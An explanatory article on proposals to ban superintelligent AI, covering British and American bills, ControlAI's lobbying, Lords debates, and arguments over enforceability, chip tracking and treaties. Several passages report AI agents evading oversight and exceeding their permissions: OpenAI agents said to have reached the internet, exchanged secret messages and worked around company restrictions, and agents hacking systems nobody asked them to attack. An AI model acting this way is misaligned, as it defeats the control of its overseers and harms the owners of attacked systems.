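Few voters treat AI as a priority. The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters and found that 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely left AI out.

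Part of the reason may be that the danger seems remote. In YouGov's survey, 43 per cent thought AI still reasoned worse than humans. Many people also worry more about other dangers. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own. A ban on superintelligence mainly addresses the second concern, and would leave many existing tools available to criminals.

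Opinion could change quickly if AI caused visible harm. Jain compares this to abortion, where polls did not show how strongly voters would react until the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022. Until something similar happens with AI, a politician who ignores majority support for a ban will probably lose few votes.

### Do the signatories want the same thing?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* specifies no law, agency or method of enforcement, and its signatories interpret it differently. Mowshowitz takes it to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence under present conditions. That reading would still allow ordinary AI development. Continuations' *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* calls it a pause on developing superintelligence. The signatory who wrote that piece had declined to support earlier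 appeals for a pause. *The perpetual technological cage* cites fairness as a reason to sign, because without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits.

These differences would matter once someone drafted a law. On Mowshowitz's reading, companies could probably train their next ordinary models, which the MIRI agreement would forbid. A signatory concerned about fairness might oppose a superintelligence owned by one company even if scientists considered it safe.

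Mowshowitz reports that Ball called the statement counterproductive and silly. Ball thought any practical version "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that without worldwide coordination, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, but that such coordination might give a global organisation almost unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

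Mowshowitz doubts that these are the only options, and others replied that governments already ban unsafe technologies without creating an all-powerful authority. Human cloning is a good example, since national governments enforce their own bans on it. But Ball's concern applies to the MIRI agreement, under which two countries would control most decisions.

Ball also objected to the condition that scientists must first agree superintelligence will be safe. In the debate that Shapira published, Ball argued that researchers could not establish this without building at least large parts of such a system. Under a ban, only an officially approved group could do so, which would give it a monopoly. Hausenloy and colleagues propose almost exactly this arrangement, so the objection applies to at least one version of a ban. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised by the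 objection because he had assumed the condition was meant to win over people like Ball. Ball has since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026).

A reader of Mowshowitz's post objected to the second condition as well, asking whether any technology from fire to mobile phones had ever had strong public support at the start. The reader feared that the ban would last more or less forever. The Future of Life Institute's poll suggests that it would not, at least if scientists first agreed that superintelligence was safe. Half of the public would then accept development, made up of the 34 per cent who were waiting for that confirmation and the 16 per cent who already accepted it.

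The statement sets no percentage for "strong public buy-in", so it is unclear whether half would count. Companies could also try to influence public opinion. Kokotajlo remembers people at OpenAI saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that the public would let them build it. The choice of poll question could matter as much as advertising. In the AI Policy Institute's polling, support for a ban fell from 63 to 21 per cent when only the alternative offered to respondents changed.

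## What have lawmakers and governments done?

In September 2026, lawmakers in Britain and the United States proposed national bans on superintelligence. Neither government supports a ban, and neither proposal is likely to become law soon. The British bill followed almost two years of lobbying by ControlAI, and the American one came from a senator who had already tried to stop construction of new data centres.

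### ControlAI's lobbying in Britain

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Over the next 16 months, about three of its employees held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians signed the group's statement, according to an assessment that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the signatories, 93 sat in the House of Commons or the House of Lords, and 32 sat in the UK's devolved legislatures.

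In the statement, these politicians warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They call for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which a licensing system would satisfy, but not for a ban.

The assessment ranks ControlAI's campaign among the fastest of its kind in recent British history. Its writers acknowledge that they belong to a community that works with ControlAI, and their comparison is somewhat generous to it. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, has gained about 45 parliamentary supporters a year, while ControlAI gained 94, or 70 without the devolved politicians. Zero Hour's supporters also backed a particular bill, which is a bigger commitment than a general call for regulation.

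AI companies had far better access to the government than ControlAI did. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 AI-related meetings with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. This is partly because ControlAI chose to concentrate on ordinary MPs and peers, but ministers control most of the time for passing laws.

### The Lords debate a moratorium

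On 29 January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister favoured a moratorium or a ban, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. The House of Lords did not vote.

Hunt offered a precedent from embryo research. In the 1980s a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed a 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory. According to Hunt, scientists could then keep them alive for only two days. Hunt argued that settling the moral question early had given British researchers an advantage. The example shows that a country can set a limit before anyone is able to reach it. But the limit did not initially stop scientists from doing anything they were able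 to do, whereas AI companies are already spending heavily to reach superintelligence.

The other five speakers had different reasons for doubt:

- Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, considered a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president.
- Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, thought nobody could enforce one. He suggested considering a law to make companies open their models to the AI Security Institute, which tests them by voluntary agreement.
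- Lord Patel also thought moratoriums would fail, and preferred regulation that let useful research continue.
- Lord Stevenson, from Hunt's own party, hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, and wanted to know how it would regulate AI instead.
- Lord Markham, a Conservative, feared that a one-sided halt would let North Korea or al-Qaeda build superintelligence first.

Markham's objection would apply to the international agreement Hunt wanted only if some countries stayed out or cheated. Markham also thought superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. That is doubtful as long as training the most advanced models requires enormous data centres.

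Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government, did not mention a moratorium. She said existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI at the point where people use it. She said the government was prepared to take further action, but she would not speculate about new laws. She argued that being a global leader in developing and deploying AI would keep Britain "safest of all".

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had already objected to regulating AI only where people use it. Such rules may work for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but they would come too late for a system that escaped control before anyone could regulate its use. The government takes the possibility of superintelligence seriously. Five days later Lord Leong, another government spokesman, told the Lords that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on national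 security (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

### A power to shut down data centres

In March 2026 Alex Sobel and 11 other MPs proposed adding emergency powers to the UK government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems in them. Ministers would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI had helped to compromise an important network, and that this could cause a catastrophe such as large-scale disruption of essential services.

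Ministers would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have to hold regular emergency exercises. If officials took direct action against an operator, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation.

An AI that had already copied itself to another country would survive the shutdown. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early June. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported that Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the Lords in September.

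The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch", arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere (Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), citing the BBC). This is a good reason not to rely on a kill switch alone. It is less convincing if an AI in a British data centre is attacking the power grid, since switching it off would at least stop that copy.

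The government then proposed a narrower measure on 19 October, an amendment to help it investigate AI-related cyber security incidents and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) probably describes the same clause in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reporting that it would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Because it is part of a government bill, this clause is much more likely to become law than anything ControlAI has drafted.

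### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

Sobel presented the bill to the Commons on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech in favour of a new law. ControlAI wrote the bill, which would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the United Kingdom. It defines superintelligence by an AI's power to defeat the British authorities. The ban would also apply to the government, so the armed forces could not build superintelligence either.

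| Offence or failure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly | Life in prison, or for a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Intentionally deploying or operating superintelligence | The same |
| Intentionally automating AI research | The same |
| Failing to take the required precautions when developing AI | A fine, which ministers would set |
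| Hiding information or disobeying inspectors | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Failing to keep records of computing customers | A civil penalty |

A company with a turnover of £10 billion could therefore have to pay £1 billion, plus up to about £1.4 million for each day the offence continued. For the most serious offences, the court would also have to confiscate and normally destroy the model, its training data and the computers involved. The text makes no exception for computers owned by a cloud company that did not know what its customer was doing.

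The bill defines more clearly than *A Narrow Path* how much AI may help with AI research. It would ban AI systems from doing a substantial part of the research while significantly influencing its aims or methods, unless a person had specified or approved these before each important stage. An engineer could still use a coding assistant. Letting an agent choose a month of experiments after a manager signed one form would probably break the law, but a company might avoid this by having the manager sign a form every day.

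The bill is stricter about chips than the earlier plan. Miotti said in 2024 that Nvidia could keep using AI to design them. But the bill lists the design of specialised AI hardware as restricted research, so Nvidia's engineers would also have to approve each important stage of that work.

Under the bill, the Home Secretary would make the largest providers of computing capacity record who used it, how much they used and, where known, for what purpose. Ministers would also have to require precautions, such as removing material on hacking from training data. Unlike the MIRI agreement, the bill sets no limit on training computation.

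To enforce these rules, inspectors could enter business premises and test AI systems. They could forbid the company from watching or recording the tests, which would make it harder to train a model to pass them. The Home Secretary could suspend work that seemed likely to break the law and contribute to superintelligence.

If an AI's skills became a material risk to national security, the Home Secretary could also restrict its use for up to six months at a time, even if the company had obeyed every rule. This resembles the shutdown power the government rejected, but the Home Secretary could use it before an AI had caused any damage. Unlike the amendment, the bill does not provide for an application to the High Court, although a company could probably still seek judicial review.

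### The duty to seek a treaty

The bill covers only projects with a substantial part of their technical or organisational work in the United Kingdom. It would probably cover much of Google DeepMind's research, since the company has its headquarters in London, but Google could move that work abroad.

Section 32 would require the government to seek a worldwide ban, with inspections and measures to persuade other countries to join. Ministers would have to host or co-host an international meeting every six months and report to Parliament each year on the negotiations. They would also have to rehearse their plans for a superintelligence emergency twice a year.

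The bill would require the British government to seek a treaty, but the government would not break the law if other countries refused. It would have to hold talks with Britain's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), while ministers could decide whether to involve China. The British prohibitions would take effect three months after the bill became law, whatever other countries did.

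Parliament would also have to correct some drafting errors. For example, the penalty for failing to take precautions refers to Section 13(7), which is about reviewing a government assessment, when the offence is in Section 13(9).

### The government refuses

On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Unlike the 125 who signed ControlAI's statement, they endorsed a ban. They make up roughly a twentieth of Parliament and include 15 former ministers (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

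The government had already said that the bill was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). In July it told the Lords about a planned bill on regulation for growth, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In October, Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported that the government was still struggling to agree how far AI rules should go.

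The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill, for 13 November. The House seems not to have held that debate, since five days later *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) described an upcoming debate as the first of its kind. Lake, a Welsh MP who had supported the shutdown amendment, wants the government to restrict superintelligence and seek an international agreement, according to *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026).

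### The American bill

In March 2026, Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to halt construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public. The bill went to a Senate committee and had no cosponsors by late April (LegisLetter's *S. 4214* (2026)).

Sanders and Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, the same day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the model might qualify as AGI, according to Axios. The two lawmakers unveiled the bill on 23 September, when it did not yet have a number (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)).

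The bill would ban superintelligence permanently, unlike the conditional prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, though Congress could repeal the ban. The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

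The pause has no fixed length. Setting up a federal department and writing major rules can easily take more than a year, and the leading American companies could not develop more advanced models during that time. But a president who wanted rapid progress could end the pause early by having the department approve weak rules.

People who broke the ban or pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

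Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Some models already deceive people, so this ban could affect products on sale today unless the department found a reliable way to remove that ability.

The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to keep other countries from building superintelligence. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without such an agreement. Their objection is reasonable, because the bill would stop American companies before it affected Chinese ones.

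### Responses in Washington

President Trump was unreceptive. At the United Nations that week, he described AI as a race and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Republicans also control Congress, where lawmakers have struggled to agree on much weaker rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). But some people on the right share Sanders's concerns. Steve Bannon attended the same conference on AI in September, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal have proposed compulsory government tests.

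Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the bill. Scholz, who was not speaking for the company, considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course.

Even some groups that worry about superintelligence had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar but called for "a more measured approach". Roll Call also quoted Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, who wanted an agreement with Beijing on basic inspections and safety standards. That would be a much smaller step than a ban, but it would require China's consent, which the bill cannot provide.

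### Canada and other countries

lgonza and a co-author report that one ControlAI employee met 100 lawmakers in Canada in about nine months. Parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed, as did a campaign to prohibit its development. The Canadian government has signed the Paris Call, which does not contain a ban, but has gone no further.

ControlAI has also briefed politicians in Germany and the United States, and says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. In the January Lords debate, Baroness Foster mentioned a Kuala Lumpur declaration, made through the Commonwealth Parliamentary Association, that called for international cooperation and a common regulatory framework. Like ControlAI's British statement, the declaration shows support for rules but not necessarily for a ban.

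### What are the bills' chances?

Out-Law explains that bills like Sobel's very rarely become law because they get little time in Parliament and usually lack government support. MPs often introduce them to draw attention to an issue, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). The American bill is also unlikely to pass. Fewer than 2 per cent of bills introduced in the 2023–24 Congress became law in their own right, and this one faces a hostile majority.

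A campaign can still succeed if it persuades the government to adopt its idea. Friends of the Earth started a campaign for a British climate law in May 2005. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion of support. The government announced its own bill 18 months after the launch, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008.

ControlAI has far less support than that. Its British subscribers have sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which may have led to five to ten of the 125 signatures. Most British politicians also accepted that climate change was a problem before Friends of the Earth began, whereas ControlAI first had to explain what superintelligence was. So far its work has led to debates, a draft law and public refusals from ministers, but no binding restriction on AI.

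### Did incidents with AI agents drive the bills?

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office presented the American bill as a direct response to recent incidents. Its announcement said that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had reached the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. It also cited cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked into other companies' systems.

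Sanders's office argued that the bill would make companies keep their promises. Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop development, and Anthropic to pause it, if a model became too dangerous for their safeguards. The office said none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That is too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra until it met stricter rules, but the company had still released the model that day.

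The incidents probably made the bills more urgent, but both efforts began earlier. Sanders had proposed the data centre moratorium in March, before OpenAI's agents made the news in July. In Britain, ControlAI had been lobbying for over a year and a half by then, and the Lords had debated superintelligence twice. Sobel did use OpenAI's troubles to argue for a ban in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*.

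The AI systems in these incidents were not superintelligent by most definitions, so banning only superintelligence would probably not have prevented the incidents. The American pause might have, if it had started early enough to keep companies from developing those models. Inspections and powers to shut systems down are a more direct response, and the British government's October amendment deals with them without restricting superintelligence.

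## Could a ban be made to hold?

President Trump sees superintelligence as a race that one country will win, and this view is also the most common reason to doubt that a ban could last. If the country with superintelligence would win every later conflict, no great power would give it up or trust a rival to do so.

### Would states give up a decisive advantage?

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more careful version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

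Supporters of a ban answer that a state gains nothing by winning a race to build something it cannot control. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, makes this argument in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. He argues that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off, so every government would lose its sovereignty, including the one that built it.

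How good this reply is depends on how likely a government thinks it is that a superintelligence would escape control. Call that chance p. Let W be the value to a government of winning with a system it controls, and D the damage if anyone's system escapes. If the rival has really stopped, carrying on is worthwhile only when:

(1 − p) × W > p × D, so p < W ÷ (W + D)

If an escape would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, a government that puts the risk of an escape above 10 per cent would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. But if the rival carries on, stopping alone does not remove that risk, and it adds the danger that the rival wins. Fear of superintelligence can therefore make both governments willing to stop together without making either willing to stop first. Each would also need a way to check that the other had stopped.

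The reply has no effect on a leader who thinks the risk is small. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for raising exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti of ControlAI cites nuclear weapons as a hopeful precedent. Miotti says people once thought nuclear non-proliferation impossible too, yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But non-proliferation let the countries with the most nuclear weapons keep them, while a ban on superintelligence would require even the leading powers to forgo the technology.

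### Would the companies slow down if others did?

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

Amodei (2026) started the exchange with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over the entire internet.

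Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed that AI development should slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed work but said the "direction is correct", according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Four days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that others in the industry disagreed.

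None of this amounts to support for a ban. Amodei says that under "pacing", companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The only measure Anthropic promised to take on its own is to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

For everything else, Amodei wants other companies or governments to move too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the agreements he would seek with rival states, from the easiest to the hardest:

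- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
- tests of new models before release, possibly through a global standards body;
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Amodei argues that neither country would give up much strategic advantage under a speed limit, because both would still be advancing. He compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison helps explain why a state might accept a limit more readily than a ban. Inspectors can count missiles, but nobody has an agreed measure of how fast AI is improving itself.

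These statements weaken the objection's assumption that the companies would fight any limit, but they are weak evidence until a company gives something up. OpenAI did postpone its stock market flotation while it continued its safety work, but it also released a more capable model in November.

The US and Chinese governments have also moved slightly closer. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. MIRI's staged plan begins with measures like this, though a hotline would not stop anyone from training a model.

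### Is a ban premature?

Miotti's essay appeared in the online magazine Persuasion on 24 June 2026. Yann LeCun responded by comparing a ban on superintelligence to a ban on jet engines in 1920. He had earlier compared the debate over extinction to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920.

A ban written today might restrict the wrong technology. LeCun has long argued that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence. If he is right, a limit on training them would hold back useful products and do little to stop a different kind of system that might eventually become dangerous. Lawmakers trying to regulate jet aircraft in 1920, 19 years before the first one flew, would have had to guess how the engines would work, and might well have restricted propeller aircraft instead.

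Past predictions about AI give some support to sceptics who believe superintelligence is far away. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton thought AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that medical schools should stop training them, but hospitals still need radiologists. Mowshowitz mentions this example in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* and calls the sceptics' belief the loudest objection to slowing down.

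Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether AI can speed up research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a widening gap between tasks with answers that a computer can check, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended work such as choosing a research question. They report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Amodei's account of faster progress since the summer suggests that AI can speed up research without doing the open-ended part well. In October, however, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration.

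Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early for anyone to use the extra time well. The models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he now thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

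This only partly answers LeCun, and it also weakens the case for a decades-long halt. If researchers learned more from the models of 2026 than from those of 2023, they might learn still more from those of 2029, which the MIRI agreement would forbid.

MIRI's main answer is that nobody can predict when dangerous abilities will appear, so governments should accept the risk of stopping too early. How much people would lose by stopping too early depends on the proposal. If superintelligence is 30 years away, a ban that covers only superintelligence would deprive them of very little in the meantime, but a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would deprive them of 30 years of better ordinary models.

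LeCun's point that a ban could target the wrong technology also still applies. Scher and colleagues say governments could extend the research restrictions to other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Officials would then have to recognise a promising approach before anyone had shown that it worked.

### Is it already too late?

Most of the evidence that a ban may become harder to enforce over time comes from supporters of a ban. Miotti thinks that within a few years superintelligence might need so few resources that governments could no longer monitor the work, and that even terrorists might eventually be able to build it. A year ago, Scher and colleagues expected their agreement to be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warned that "the technical situation could deteriorate" if they waited.

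Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, PBS News reported. Chinese companies had also been using Nvidia chips in other countries over the internet. An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

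Rented chips are a much smaller problem for a treaty than smuggled ones, because inspectors can find a commercial data centre and its owner can cut off a customer, while smuggled chips could be anywhere. If the November rule makes renting harder, it may increase demand for smuggled chips, which would make a later treaty harder to verify.

The rule also provides some evidence that limits on chips still work. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access completely. Better methods have apparently not yet removed the need for large numbers of chips.

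Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to search for old chips even though, as skeptics point out, new ones will soon outnumber them. They say the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. They also reject a voluntary register, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that makes forecasts about AI, estimates that a search by the United States and China could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips (Alexander 2026, *Introducing Plan A*). Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so the missing 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that up to a million could be unaccounted for. If the 300,000 were as fast as H100s and all in one place, they could repeat the largest known training run in about 19 days. Even a very successful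 search could therefore miss enough chips to train a model that matches a leading one from 2025.

**Models.** Governments can seize chips, but they cannot recall a model that people around the world have downloaded. They have much more control while a company keeps the model's weights private. Miotti says Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April 2026 because it was so good at cyberattacks, and later released a restricted version called Fable 5. The Trump administration then used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, which forced Anthropic to disable them. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protections that do not depend on restricting access to AI.

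The drafts' limits have also become looser since they were written. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability threefold a year, a model trained at MIRI's ceiling today would be about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the agreement appeared. To restore the original margin, governments would have to lower the ceiling to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, the largest unmonitored cluster should shrink at the same rate, from 16 H100s to about five, which is fewer than a standard server contains.

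Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic step of having governments dismantle existing AI chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against this because it would also end the use of existing AI, and because they were optimistic that inspections and a firm response would be enough.

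It is probably too late to adopt the 2025 draft unchanged, but governments could limit the largest projects now, because these still need huge data centres and chips from a few factories. If governments wait, they could still find the data centres for some time, but every capable model published in the meantime would stay in circulation.

### Who would hold the power?

A ban would give governments new powers to track chips, inspect companies and question scientists. Dean Ball fears that coordinating it worldwide would create an organisation with almost unchecked power. Alexander supports a slowdown but shares some of this concern. He thinks governments could slow the improvement of chips and algorithms with little disruption, but that stopping it entirely might require measures that looked authoritarian, or slowing the economy as a whole.

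Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the agreement, but think the present course is worse. They expect it to lead to a private company building superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to control it, perhaps 1 to 10 people would have unrivalled economic and military power. They also point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To prevent abuse, they suggest narrowly defined powers, openness about how officials use them, and control by several countries.

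This argument and MIRI's claim that nobody could control a superintelligence cover different outcomes, though they may seem to conflict. Humanity may die out if the builders lose control, and the builders may rule everyone else if they keep it.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of a ban in particular, because it compares a ban with having hardly any rules. Strict licensing or a slowdown supervised by several countries could also keep superintelligence out of the hands of ten people. Both would need inspections too, but might not need to make research illegal.

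Some parts of a ban would restrict people's freedom more than others. Cameras in a few hundred huge data centres would hardly affect ordinary people. Reviewing scientists' papers, monitoring their computers and interviewing them about their work would be far more intrusive, and governments could use the same methods against critics. Pressure for such scrutiny of scientists would grow as AI came to need fewer chips.

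The surveillance objection is therefore stronger against a halt like MIRI's, which restricts research and has no end date, than against a short halt that applies only to big data centres.

### Could society adapt instead?

Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into preparing society for powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They now call advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will.

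Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. People who expect superintelligence to transform everything tend to ignore such obstacles, while people who distrust AI tend to treat them as settling the question. Kapoor and colleagues would instead ask how regulators could test drugs faster without making them less safe.

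They criticise some of the AI industry's strongest opponents for relying mainly on slower progress to keep people safe. They think making models behave well is only one of many defences, and that the most neglected is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. But they accept that slowing change can buy valuable time.

Scher and colleagues think adaptation would fail against some threats. Attacking may take far fewer resources than defending, as could be the case with biological weapons. Attackers may also have the better tools at first, even where defenders would eventually win. Programmers might one day secure all essential computer systems, but AI could break into many of them before then. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapons that nobody had prepared for.

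The Mythos model gives some support to the point about timing. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the US National Security Agency, as saying that the model broke into almost all the agency's classified systems within hours. If some of the best-protected networks in the world were that vulnerable, hospitals and water companies could hardly have been ready. Anthropic withheld the model, which gave defenders some time, so in this case restraint and resilience worked together.

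Slow institutions also protect people only from AI that has to wait for their approval. A hospital will not use a new drug until regulators approve it, but a hostile AI agent would act without approval. Resilience is worth having under any of the proposals, and would be essential if a ban failed. It can replace a ban only if AI never becomes able to defeat all the defences at once, and Kapoor and colleagues and the MIRI researchers disagree about whether AI will become able to do that.

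### Would a slowdown work better than a halt?

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four others. It describes, year by year, what the project would like governments to do. The plan would delay superintelligence until about 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look*.

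The plan would work roughly as follows, by Alexander's account:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them into data centres that both can audit.
2. From the early 2030s companies train more powerful models there, below a ceiling on capability. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
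3. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI about as able as the most brilliant humans. These systems work on alignment inside data centres that they should be unable to escape from.
4. Around 2040, once people are very sure that the systems are aligned, development continues towards superintelligence.

According to the paper, China might agree to a ban because it shares many American worries and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The equipment for monitoring the data centres does not exist yet, but the paper predicts that it will take only one or two years to develop.

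Alexander's main reason for not stopping for longer is that agreements collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The table shows how an agreement's odds of surviving fall over time if it has the same chance of collapsing every year.

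| Yearly chance of collapse | Still in force after 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 61% |
| 3% | 74% | 54% | 40% | 22% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% | 8% |

Nobody knows which annual failure rate in the table applies to AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted more than half a century, but a treaty that holds back the most profitable industry in the world would probably be under more strain. Even with a 1 per cent chance of failure each year, a 50-year halt would have about a two in five chance of ending early.

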